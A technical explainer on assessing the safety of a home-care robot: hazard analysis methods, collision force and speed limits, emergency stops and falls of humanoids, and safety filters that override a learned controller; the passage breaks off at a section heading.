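These are failures of a safety function. For an injury to follow, somebody has to need that function before anyone finds the fault, and the missing protection has to make the difference:

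injuries from these failures = failures × chance that someone needs the function before anyone finds the fault × chance of injury when it doesn't act

Suppose the function that reverses the elbow joint fails in 20 robots. If a self-test finds the fault by the next morning, fingers may get into the joint in only one or two of those homes. If the function that holds the arm steady fails in 20 robots, it could injure far more people, because someone may already be leaning on the arm when it fails.

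There could also be more than 20 injuries, because the figure leaves out bad decisions by the model and the lack of safety functions that nobody thought to include. It is also based on failures occurring at random across the fleet, but a faulty update or an attacker could disable the same function in every robot at once.

### Instructions without end

Finding hazards and estimating risk both start from a list of what the machine does. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the traditional approach fails at this step, because experts list the risks of a finite set of functions, while instructions in ordinary language give a home robot an effectively infinite range of tasks.

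A hypothetical robot that can do 30 things with each of 100 household objects has 3,000 simple tasks. If it can do two at once, there are about 4.5 million possible pairs, such as helping the woman up while holding her tea. A workshop could not review them all, even without considering who else is in the room.

ISO 13482 is of limited help because it was written when care robots made only simple decisions on their own. ISO's guide says the manufacturer carries full responsibility for a robot's autonomous actions and must judge carefully which ones to allow. The guide also says later editions are expected to cover more.

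Having the robot refuse some instructions is one way to shorten the list. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) points out that most planners built on language models produce a plan for any command without checking whether it is dangerous. It proposes a gate that checks each instruction, and then each plan, before the robot acts. Such a gate could catch an order to throw a knife. But it would stop the robot from combining two reasonable requests, such as "help me up" and "bring my tea", only if somebody had already recognised the combination as a hazard.

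### Generating hazards from the instruction

ARGOS, which Chen and colleagues presented in February 2026, tries to find such combinations automatically. It starts from a short scenario, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. A parser picks out the risk factors, such as the child and the delivery, and the system looks up the physical properties of each in a rule base written by experts. The entry for a child gives a height of 80 to 120 cm and a sideways acceleration that can exceed 2 m/s². A language model then combines up to three factors into a possible accident. In the two-factor version, removing either factor must make the accident impossible.

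In the example of a robot carrying hot soup, the model described a child darting across, the robot making an emergency stop, and the soup spilling and scalding the child without the robot touching anyone. In a second stage, the model receives relevant passages from safety standards, along with the robot's physical limits, and writes a requirement. Here, it required the robot to limit its braking whenever it carried something hot.

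A tired workshop team could easily miss this hazard. However, braking more gently lengthens the stopping distance. A robot moving at 1 m/s stops in 25 cm if it brakes at 2 m/s², but needs a full metre at 0.5 m/s². Gentler braking therefore protects the child from the soup but makes a collision more likely, unless the robot also slows down early. A lid on the bowl would ease this conflict, and under ISO 12100 it takes priority over the braking requirement. ARGOS produces requirements for control functions, so it is not designed to suggest a lid.

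Chen and colleagues tested ARGOS on 48 starting scenarios involving vulnerable people, difficult surroundings or risky objects, which it expanded into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared it with two ways of prompting the same language model: a plain prompt and one that made the model reason through the physics step by step. A second language model scored the results out of 10. ARGOS scored 8.21 for uncovering rare or hidden hazards, compared with 6.73 for the plain prompt and 6.57 for the step-by-step prompt.

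Three human reviewers then scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced each one. On the same measure, they gave ARGOS 7.26, the plain prompt 6.43 and the step-by-step prompt 5.29. The language model's scores were about 1.5 points higher than the reviewers' overall. It had also scored the step-by-step prompt slightly above the plain one in this sample, while the reviewers dismissed much of the step-by-step output as "Correct Nonsense". In one case about delivering hot water, the step-by-step output repeated the risk of slipping six times.

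ARGOS came first with both kinds of judge, which is some evidence in its favor. But the human scores varied widely, so its 0.83-point lead over the plain prompt is uncertain. A more serious problem for an assessor is that the scores cover only the hazards ARGOS found, not the ones it missed. The prompt also forbids the model to add any object or event that the starting scenario doesn't mention, unless the task logically requires it. If the scenario's writer leaves out the cat, ARGOS won't identify accidents involving it. Chen and colleagues see the system as an assistant to experts, which seems the right use for it.

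*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, March 2026) proposes turning the list of hazards into training data. Engineers list everything worth protecting, including psychological safety, then the ways each item is vulnerable, and then specific chains of events that could cause harm. A simulator produces thousands of variations of each chain, labeled to show what is unsafe, and engineers fine-tune the robot's models on them.

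One example is a humanoid robot in a kindergarten that must put objects, such as a can, at least 10 cm from the edge of a table in case a child bumps into the table. The simulated scenes vary the tables, the weight of the can and the lighting. The models learn from these scenes to detect the edge and to override a plan that would put the can too close to it.

The kindergarten is an illustration rather than an experiment, and Odinokov and Yavorskiy don't derive the 10 cm from how far a can moves when a child hits the table. If the rule is inadequate, a robot that obeys it perfectly could still be unsafe. People also have to list the hazards themselves, so the pipeline may help the home robot avoid known dangers but does little about the ones nobody has thought of.

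### Looking for unsafe commands

ARGOS and the data pipeline both identify hazards from the people and objects in a scene. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands a controller gives, and the analyst asks when each command would be dangerous. Its developers wanted a method for accidents in which no part breaks.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the cars. Checking each car for faulty parts would not have revealed this hazard, because no part had failed.

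The analyst first names the losses and hazards, then draws a diagram of which controller commands what and what feedback it gets. After that comes the search for unsafe commands. Thomas (2013) distinguishes four types, which for the home robot's command to support the woman as she stands might look like this:

- The robot doesn't give the command when safety requires it: she is already rising and reaches for an arm that isn't there.
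- It gives the command when that is unsafe: it starts to lift her while its other hand holds the tea.
- It gives the command too early or too late: it pulls before both her feet are on the floor.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long: it lets go before she has found her balance.

In STPA, the analyst turns the accident with the tea into a constraint: the robot must put down anything hot before it offers an arm. The analyst then looks for reasons the robot might violate it. For example, the woman's shoulder might hide the cup from the camera, so that the software treats the robot's hand as empty. The analyst also considers broken parts, since a dead sensor could lead to the same mistake.

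This partly solves the problem of endless instructions. An analyst can go through the robot's physical actions, such as grip, release, lift, step and halt, because they are limited in number however many sentences the woman can say. The situations in which each action is unsafe remain open-ended. STPA also produces no failure rate, so the assessor still needs the three questions from ISO 13849-1 to decide how reliably a safety function must enforce each constraint.

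According to the handbook, STPA has found all the causes that older methods found in every comparison so far, and more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because the developers are describing their own method and report no exceptions. Their point that accidents can happen without any part breaking is still sound, and the robot deaths of 1981 and 1984 fit it well.

STPA is harder to apply to a learned controller, because nobody can point to the place in the network where it makes a particular decision. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for controllers that learn by trial and error. It splits the task into phases and tests the controller in each one under worsening conditions. The test case is a simulated delivery drone, and the three phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The disturbances include noisy sensors,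 a field of view that is up to half blocked, and wind of up to 40 mph. The results set the conditions in which the drone may fly and show what to change in training.

For the home robot, the phases of helping the woman up might be approaching, taking her arm, lifting, steadying and letting go. An engineer could block half the camera view in each phase and see when the robot lets go too soon. Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method can't give formal guarantees, so it would find many weaknesses in the robot without showing that none are left. People also still have to interpret the results by hand.

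Engineers who use a language model for any of this work also need to check the tool itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and finds hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, a tampered description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed before errors are resolved. If ARGOS left the scald off the home robot's hazard list, the designers might never find out.

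### Common errors

Many assessments carry over the factory assumption that the people near a machine are trained adults. This affects the ratings because the chance of avoiding harm depends partly on the operator's qualifications and reactions. ARGOS's rule base describes elderly people as slower to respond to movement and less stable when something disturbs their upper body, and toddlers as having fingers that fit into gaps as narrow as 5 mm. If a visiting toddler could lose a fingertip in the home robot's elbow, the injury is no longer slight, and the required level rises from c to d even if the visits are rare.

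Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, suggests that a manufacturer whose system isn't designed for untrained users can address this through instructions, warnings, training and controls on deployment. That may work in a warehouse, but restricting a home robot to trained users would exclude almost everyone who would use it.

The assessment should also cover foreseeable misuse, not just the use that the manual describes. Hauke and colleagues note that such misuse includes defeating safeguards. People usually do this because the safeguard annoys them. If the tilt limit makes the robot take four minutes to bring the tea, somebody in the family will look for a way round it. A better design would carry a sealed mug at a normal pace. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue that the existing standard, ISO 13482, lacks requirements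 to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and overlooks crowds, social norms and people's misbehaviour. The manufacturer should consider these gaps before letting the robot accompany the woman to the shops.

The hardest error to spot is treating a made-up probability as a measurement. Hauke and colleagues say that human behaviour and technical failure are difficult to estimate numerically, yet a figure such as "0.3 falls per year" looks the same in an assessment whether it comes from data on a thousand robots or a guess in a meeting. Even a correct calculation can mislead. For a door switch that operates once a day, Lundteigen calculates a mean time to dangerous failure of 547,945 years. The formula extrapolates from wear per operation, so the result shows that the switch won't wear out from use, but not that it will last that long or withstand damp or bad wiring.

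Leveson and Thomas illustrate the risk of relying on such figures with the case of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The home robot's assessor can guard against this by recording whether each number is a measurement, a figure borrowed from another machine or a guess, and by replacing the guesses as injury records come in.

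## Keeping contact with the body below the level of injury

A robot can hurt a person by bumping into them. Engineers have two established ways to prevent this. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it is still before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits for the body.

Both methods come from industry. ISO/TS 15066 described them in detail in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporated them. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts and finds that the distance formula is now in a binding annex. The body limits are in an advisory annex, although the binding text refers to them. The home robot is outside the standard's scope, but these are the obvious figures to borrow.

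### Distance or gentle contact

Keeping a distance suits a robot that is fast, heavy or carrying something sharp. The robot can work at full speed while nobody is near, and a person's frailty matters less if nothing touches them. However, this approach takes up space and frequently interrupts the robot's work.

Gentle contact suits close work, but the robot has to be slow or light, and low force doesn't remove every hazard. A kitchen knife, for example, can cut with very little force, which is one reason to assess the whole job and not just the arm. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that under the 2025 standard only an application can count as collaborative, not a robot. They warn that people who think robots described as collaborative are inherently safe may leave out necessary controls.

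The home robot needs both methods. It can keep its distance while it carries tea across the room, but it has to touch the woman to steady her.

### How much distance the robot needs

The robot must start to stop while the person is still far enough away. The required gap is a sum:

protective distance = person's travel + robot's travel while reacting + robot's braking distance + allowances for sensing error

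The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, so their travel covers the whole time until it stops. The allowances account for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

Suppose the home robot moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2.0 m/s², which takes another 0.5 seconds. A visitor walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the standard assumption for a walking adult, and the allowances come to 0.33 m. These are the figures in a worked case from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026):

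- Person's travel: 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 m
- Robot's travel while reacting: 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m
- Robot's braking distance: 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.0) = 0.25 m
- Allowances: 0.33 m
- Protective distance: 1.90 m

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so stopping the robot sooner shortens the distance by more than the reduction in braking distance alone. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated only 1.17 m for a factory arm with the same top speed. Their arm reacted in 0.1 seconds and stopped in another 0.43, and they accounted for the size of the operator's body separately.

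The result is accurate only if its inputs are, and these change as brakes wear, floors get slippery and dust settles on sensors. In the worked case, a robot 2.0 m from a person seems to have 10 cm to spare, but it is 86 cm too close under the degraded conditions that *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* considers.

The tea causes a similar problem. If the robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s² to avoid spilling it, the protective distance grows to 5.05 m, which is longer than many living rooms. Carrying the tea at 0.3 m/s reduces the distance to 1.76 m, even with the gentle braking. The walking speed is also an assumption, and a grandchild running at 3 m/s would require a distance of 2.88 m in the original case.

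Legs make the stopping time harder to predict. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a work cell at Siemens around a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, partly because a robot on one foot has to put the other down before it can stand still. Delays in the sensors and the wireless link brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. A person walks 1.76 m in that time, which is more than the width of the 3 m by 1.5 m cell.

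How close to a person a robot can work also depends on its sensors. Factories usually surround the robot with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops it when somebody crosses them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a more flexible approach, in which sensors track the person continuously and software calculates everywhere the person and the robot could be by the time the robot stops. The software halts the robot only if those regions might overlap, so the robot can keep working with someone about 20 cm away. In a home, the cameras would need to be able to see a toddler behind the sofa.

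The two methods also work well together. Svarny and colleagues had a robot arm move objects while an operator repeatedly reached in to replace one, and they compared five ways of protecting the operator. The arm finished soonest when it ran at full speed until a body part came within 1.33 m, then slowed to a speed suitable for contact, and stopped only if the operator's head came within 0.60 m. They pointed out that their depth camera was not safety-rated, so the experiment shows how the methods could be combined but not that the arrangement was reliable enough to protect people.

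### How fast the robot may touch someone

The force of a collision is known only once it happens, so engineers convert force limits into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues derive it from a simple model in which the robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k.

1. As the robot presses into the flesh, it slows down and the body part speeds up. The flesh is most compressed when both move at the same speed. Total momentum stays the same, so this shared speed is m_R v ÷ (m_R + m_H).
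2. At that moment the two masses have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H). This combined moving mass, μ, is always smaller than either of the two masses.
3. The missing energy is now in the compressed flesh. A spring that pushes back with force F holds F² ÷ 2k.
4. Setting ½μv² equal to F² ÷ 2k gives the highest speed that keeps the force at or below F:

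v = F / √(μk)

What happens after the moment of greatest compression doesn't affect the result, so it makes no difference whether the robot bounces off.

ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on the chest to 140 N and gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg, according to the table reprinted in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The force limit applies to sustained contact, and for contact shorter than half a second it doubles to 280 N.

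Suppose the home robot's arm has an effective mass of 10 kg. The specification's rule of thumb for effective mass is half the mass of the moving parts, plus the full mass of the load, so the arm could have 20 kg of moving parts and an empty hand.

μ = (10 × 40) ÷ (10 + 40) = 8 kg

v = 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s

At this speed, the chest absorbs about 1.6 J and compresses by 11 mm. A 160 g apple has about the same energy after falling one metre. If the robot walks into the woman instead, its full 80 kg is moving, so μ rises to about 27 kg and the speed limit drops to 0.34 m/s.

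The table applies the formula to other parts of the body, again for a brief impact from a 10 kg arm. The first three columns of figures come from the reprinted specification.

| Body part | Sustained force limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed limit for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.24 m/s |
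| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.78 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.36 m/s |

A hand can tolerate a faster impact than a chest mainly because it is light and moves out of the way. The lower legs have the lowest speed limit in the table because the specification treats them as having the mass of the whole body, on the grounds that a standing person can't pull a leg back. This limit matters for a walking robot because its feet and knees are level with a person's shins.

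The head needs separate treatment. The specification lists limits of 130 N for the skull and 65 N for the face, but Svarny and colleagues (2019) read it as forbidding any contact between a moving robot and the head. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face. When the woman is sitting, her face is roughly level with the robot's hands, so the robot should stay away from her head even when it is allowed to touch her arm.

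### Where the formula can mislead

The model assumes that the body part is free to move. If the woman is sitting against the back of an armchair, her chest can't retreat. Her mass is then effectively infinite, so μ equals the full 10 kg of the arm. The contact may also last, which brings back the limit of 140 N:

v = 140 ÷ √(10 × 25,000) = 0.28 m/s

That is less than half the limit for a chest that is free to move. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's formula doesn't explicitly cover this case, and recommend the stricter calculation when someone might be trapped.

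A small point of contact also lowers the limit, because the specification restricts pressure as well as force. In the 2019 experiment, Svarny and colleagues assumed that the arm would press on one square centimetre of the chest. The pressure limit then allowed a force of 240 N and a speed of 0.50 m/s for their slightly heavier arm. Halving the area would halve the speed, so a protruding screw or the corner of a tray could cancel the benefit of carefully rounding the arm.

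The rule of thumb for the robot's mass is also crude, because the mass that a person feels depends on the robot arm's posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues show that the rule often overestimates this mass, which makes the robot needlessly slow, but underestimates it in some postures, which could make the robot unsafe.

These errors can be large. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,250 collision measurements with three robots, some of them fitted with a padded skin with contact sensors. In brief impacts, the padding alone cut the force by about 40%. In some set-ups, a robot could move up to four times as fast as the formula allows and still stay within the force limits.

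They also extended the formula to include the energy that a soft cover absorbs. One of their pads can compress by 16 mm and has a stiffness of 3 N/mm, so it absorbs about 0.4 J before it is fully compressed. On the home robot's arm, this pad would raise the speed limit for chest contact from 0.63 to 0.70 m/s.

This doesn't mean that manufacturers can generally go four times as fast, because the forces also depended on the direction of impact and on how the robot stopped after detecting contact. Svarny and colleagues concluded that measurements on the actual set-up are essential. The 2025 standard requires such measurements for applications that allow contact. Engineers would have to repeat them for the home robot in many postures, with and without something in its hands.

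Steadying the woman raises a different problem, because the specification's limits are for unintended contact. A woman of 60 kg weighs about 590 N. If her knees give way and the robot has to support half her weight by her forearm, it must apply almost 300 N, nearly twice the sustained limit of 160 N. The robot would have to exceed the limit to keep her from falling. That might bruise her arm, but a bruise is much less serious than a broken hip.

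The designer could avoid some of this conflict by having the robot support her around the waist or under both arms, where the load spreads over a larger area. The robot may still need a separate, higher limit for catching her. The manufacturer itself would have to justify that limit and make sure the robot applies it only when she is really falling.

### The experiments behind the limits

ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits at the point where contact starts to hurt. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that unintended contact must not go beyond this point and that even slight injuries are unacceptable. The onset of pain is a practical boundary because researchers can find it without injuring anyone.

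Many of the figures come from one University of Mainz study, described by Zanella and colleagues. In that study, researchers slowly pressed an instrument against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which the pressing began to hurt.

Slow pressing is a good model for a trapped hand but not for a blow. The specification sets its limits for brief impacts by multiplying its limits for slow pressing. Other evidence supports a factor of about two, but it is more limited. According to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, most earlier studies tested only pinching or clamping. Its own clinical trial tested impacts, but covered only two places on the body and two contact surfaces because time and money were limited.

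Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested impacts more widely. They built a collision device and used it on 90 Korean men, three times at each of 15 places on the body. The volunteers included no women or children.

Contact at the limits in ISO/TS 15066 may hurt a healthy adult but probably won't injure one. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, volunteers began to feel pain below those limits but asked to stop only above them, and very few had even minor bruises afterwards.

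Part of the explanation may be statistical. The study uses the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds as its representative value, a choice it attributes to ISO/TS 15066 and related research. About three-quarters of the volunteers therefore felt pain at or below that force.

Researchers can ask a healthy adult to accept some pain to find a limit for a robot, but it is much harder to justify hurting a child or a frail person, such as an 85-year-old with brittle bones. These studies are therefore least likely to include the people who most need protection.

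Engineers can't safely extrapolate from the adults who were tested. Park and colleagues assumed that pain begins before even a mild injury does. That is reasonable for healthy men, but a home robot's user might have thin skin that tears easily, or nerve damage that dulls pain, so she could be injured before she feels any.

The formula doesn't help with children either. Changing only the chest mass, from 40 kg for an adult to 10 kg for a child, raises the speed limit from 0.63 to 0.79 m/s, because a lighter body moves away more easily. A sensible limit also requires the force a child can tolerate and the stiffness of a child's chest, which these experiments don't provide. A small child's head is also about as high as the robot's hips and lowered hands.

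The manufacturer could halve the permitted force for the woman, which would halve the chest limit to 0.31 m/s. This would be a sensible precaution, but none of these experiments shows that half is enough. For visiting children, the better choice is to keep the robot at a distance or have it stand still while they are in the room.

### Why an emergency stop can be dangerous

Both methods depend on the robot being able to stop safely. This is fairly easy for a robot arm bolted to the floor, because the control system cuts the power and brakes lock the joints. But a dynamically stable robot falls over if it loses power.

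Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine is still, then removes it. Category 2 brings the machine to a stop and leaves the power on. For a two-legged robot, Category 0 is usually the most dangerous. Category 1 works only if the robot finishes in a position it can hold without its motors, such as sitting or kneeling. Category 2 keeps the robot standing as long as its software, sensors and motors keep working.

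Ding and colleagues show how relying on balance software to stop a humanoid affects the reliability calculation. In a conventional emergency stop from Siemens, two monitored switches cut the power, and together they fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours, well within performance level e. In the humanoid cell, the balance software performs the stop on an ordinary computer, and nobody has established a failure rate for it. The stop itself therefore can't yet meet the usual standards, although everything up to the stop command can.

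They also interrupted the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as one stop in five.

Manufacturers have started to build controlled stops into their products. In March 2025, the American company Agility Robotics announced a Category 1 stop for its humanoid Digit. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that Digit's safety controller has functions that meet performance level d. Meeting that level doesn't by itself show that the robot will keep its balance during the stop.

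Whether a robot can stop without falling depends on what it is doing when the command arrives. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict this. They triggered the stop at many moments in a simulated task and recorded whether the robot fell. Most moments are easy to classify, so they then collected more examples near the boundary between success and failure. While the robot works, the network can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a position where it can no longer stop safely. The method assumes a known task and environment, so it suits a factory better than a home.

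Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a humanoid robot to stop regardless of its task. In simulation, it stopped upright from 96.4% of 179,650 starting poses and movements taken from recordings of people. Before it stops, two networks predict whether it can stay upright. If either predicts a fall, the motors only resist the movement, so the robot falls less violently.

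When the networks approved an upright stop, they were right 99.78% of the time, which still means one fall in about 450 approved stops. At one such stop a day, the home robot would fall a little less than once a year. A slow household robot should do better, because the recordings included much more vigorous movement. Even so, this is far below the reliability engineers expect of a safety function. The robot also still falls whenever the networks correctly reject an upright stop.

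If an attacker sends a false stop command to a factory arm, it usually only interrupts production, but the same command might make a walking robot fall. Security engineers therefore have to protect a walking robot's stop function against unwanted activation as well as against being disabled.

### How much energy a fall releases

The energy of a fall is the robot's weight multiplied by how far its centre of mass drops. If the home robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor:

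80 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 700 J

This is about 450 times the 1.6 J in the chest example, and is the most the fall itself could deliver to a person. The person would receive less because the robot's centre of mass is still some way above the floor when it is lying down, the joints and the floor absorb part of the energy, and the robot may only graze the person. But if 1% reached the woman's chest, that would be 7 J, more than four times the energy at the limit for a brief impact.

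The danger continues after the impact. The robot weighs about 785 N, and a fifth of that resting on her chest would exceed the sustained limit of 140 N. In the IEEE study group's report on humanoid standards, Oitzman, Prather and Little warn that a humanoid of more than 60 kg may trap pets, toddlers or elderly people if it fails. The woman might be unable to push the robot off or reach a phone, so the manufacturer should plan how it will get off her or call for help after a fall.

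The most direct remedy is to make the robot lighter. A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass at the same height would release about 265 J in a fall. That is still a lot of energy, so designers also have to consider how the robot falls and who is near it.

### Four ways to make falls less dangerous

The German company Neura Robotics tries to control how its two-legged 4NE1 falls. The robot weighs about 80 kg, like the home robot. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, John Keilman reports the founder's explanation that if a knee stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. A vertical collapse endangers a smaller area than a sideways fall and lets the joints absorb some of the energy, but it doesn't help someone holding the robot's arm. This account also comes from the company's founder,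 which makes it weaker evidence than a published test.

Agility lowers the robot before anyone gets close. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the company's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, watches for people and then moves out of their way, stops or drops to its knees. A kneeling robot is less likely to topple, and if kneeling halves the height of its centre of mass, it also halves the energy of a fall.

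Kneeling takes time, though. If detecting a person and kneeling together took two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m, so the robot would have to see them from further away than that. This is easier in a warehouse aisle than in a hallway with a blind corner. A robot that kneels whenever the woman approaches also can't hand her a cup or help her stand, and the sudden movement might frighten her.

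Wheels remove most of the risk of falling. The American company Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low, and its co-founder told Keilman that the robot "will not fall". That is too confident for a robot that people lean on. If an 80 kg robot's wheels are 25 cm from its centre line, a sideways pull of about 200 N at a height of one metre is enough to tip it, which is a third of the weight of a 60 kg woman. A wider or heavier base would help. Unlike a two-legged robot, a wheeled one stays upright when its power fails, but its main drawback is that it cannot climb stairs.

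Fences are the most reliable way to protect people from a falling robot, if they are strong enough or far enough from the robot. Keilman describes Agility's robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. An ISO panel expects to publish a standard on the stability of such robots by mid-2028, and until then a fence is a simple solution for factory owners. But a fence won't work for a robot whose job is to help someone out of a chair.

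For the worked case, the wheeled base is the best choice if the home has no stairs that the robot must climb. The choice depends mainly on what the robot does while the woman has her weight on its arm. It should stand still and hold the arm in place, because collapsing, kneeling or backing away would remove her support and could cause the fall that the robot is there to prevent. A two-legged robot can do this only while its motors, sensors and balance software all work, but a wheeled robot can have brakes that lock the wheels and joints when the power fails, so she can still hold on to it.

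## Setting limits on a controller that has learned its behaviour

Brakes and force limits restrict how a home robot moves, but a learned model still determines what it does. The robot could stay within every speed and force limit and still pour hot water over someone's hand. Engineers therefore have to limit the model's decisions too, even though they cannot review those decisions in advance.

### From an instruction to a movement

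Some developers divide the work between two models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, in which a reasoning model watches the video feed, talks with people and plans the steps of a task. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns it into movement. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a humanoid robot is asked to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. It walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Longer tasks can take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

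A vision-language-action model learns largely from recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering them. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until its output resembles the recorded movements. When someone says "help me up", the model outputs joint positions like those that accompanied similar words and pictures in its training data. No line of code contains the rule "put down hot drinks before helping someone up". The model may put the drink down first in a hundred tests, then fail to do so when a mug has an unfamiliar shape.

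Engineers have trouble checking a learned model. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Ransalu Senanayake of Arizona State University says that nobody can inspect the inside of these networks as they would a traditional model. Rajesh Velegalati of the testing company Keysight often gets different outputs from the same prompt. Random selection among several likely outputs is a more common cause of this than the AI learning, which is his explanation. Developers can make a test repeatable by switching off the randomness, but the answer may still be wrong, and a small change in the scene can still alter it.

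### Why a performance level doesn't cover the model

A robot can injure someone even when all its parts are working properly. In 2022 a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger. David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics told Semiconductor Engineering that the boy hadn't taken his hand away before the robot made its move.

A performance level suits a part such as a relay or a sensor, which wears out at a rate engineers can estimate. When a learned model produces a bad action, the hardware is still working correctly. Every robot that runs the same model will repeat the mistake in similar situations.

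ISO 13849-1 requires measures against design mistakes in software. Developers specify what the program must do, then check that it does. This works poorly for a neural network whose decisions nobody can trace to particular parts of it.

An alternative is to measure how often the model makes a dangerous decision. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the upper limit of level d, would take about 3 million hours of realistic use without a dangerous decision. A hundred test robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours. An update could change the model's behaviour in ways that the earlier hours don't cover, so the count would have to start again.

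### A simple layer that can override the model

The usual remedy is a safety filter, a separate component that checks each command and alters or blocks unsafe ones. The filter can be a short program with one job, so engineers can verify it thoroughly and assign it a performance level without understanding the model.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. To keep the home robot at least d_min from a person, an engineer can use the remaining gap:

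h = d − d_min

Here d is the current distance to the person. The rule is that h may shrink no faster than a fixed multiple, α, of its current value. If the person stands still, h shrinks at exactly the robot's approach speed v, so the rule becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α at 2 per second and d_min at 0.5 m, the robot may approach at up to 1.4 m/s from 1.2 m away, up to 0.4 m/s from 0.7 m, and not at all from 0.5 m.

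Suppose the woman is standing still 0.7 m away and the model commands 1.0 m/s towards her and 0.3 m/s sideways:

1. The sensors measure the distance, 0.7 m.
2. The filter calculates the limit: 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4 m/s.
3. It compares this with the part of the command that points towards her, 1.0 m/s.
4. It reduces that part to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways part alone.
5. The robot moves for a fraction of a second, and the cycle starts again with a new measurement.

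The robot never crosses the boundary because the permitted speed falls in proportion to the gap. If the robot always moves at the limit, the gap after t seconds is the starting gap multiplied by e^(−αt). When the robot starts at 1.2 m, the gap is initially 0.7 m, then about 9 cm after one second and just over 1 cm after two. For an arm with many joints, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one the model gave.

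Feng and colleagues suggest measuring this kind of control by how often the robot satisfies its barrier condition and how fast its hardware interlocks respond. They also want such safeguards used alongside training that teaches the model to follow instructions. The filter should run on the robot itself. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind's November 2026 model, runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands.

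### What the proof assumes

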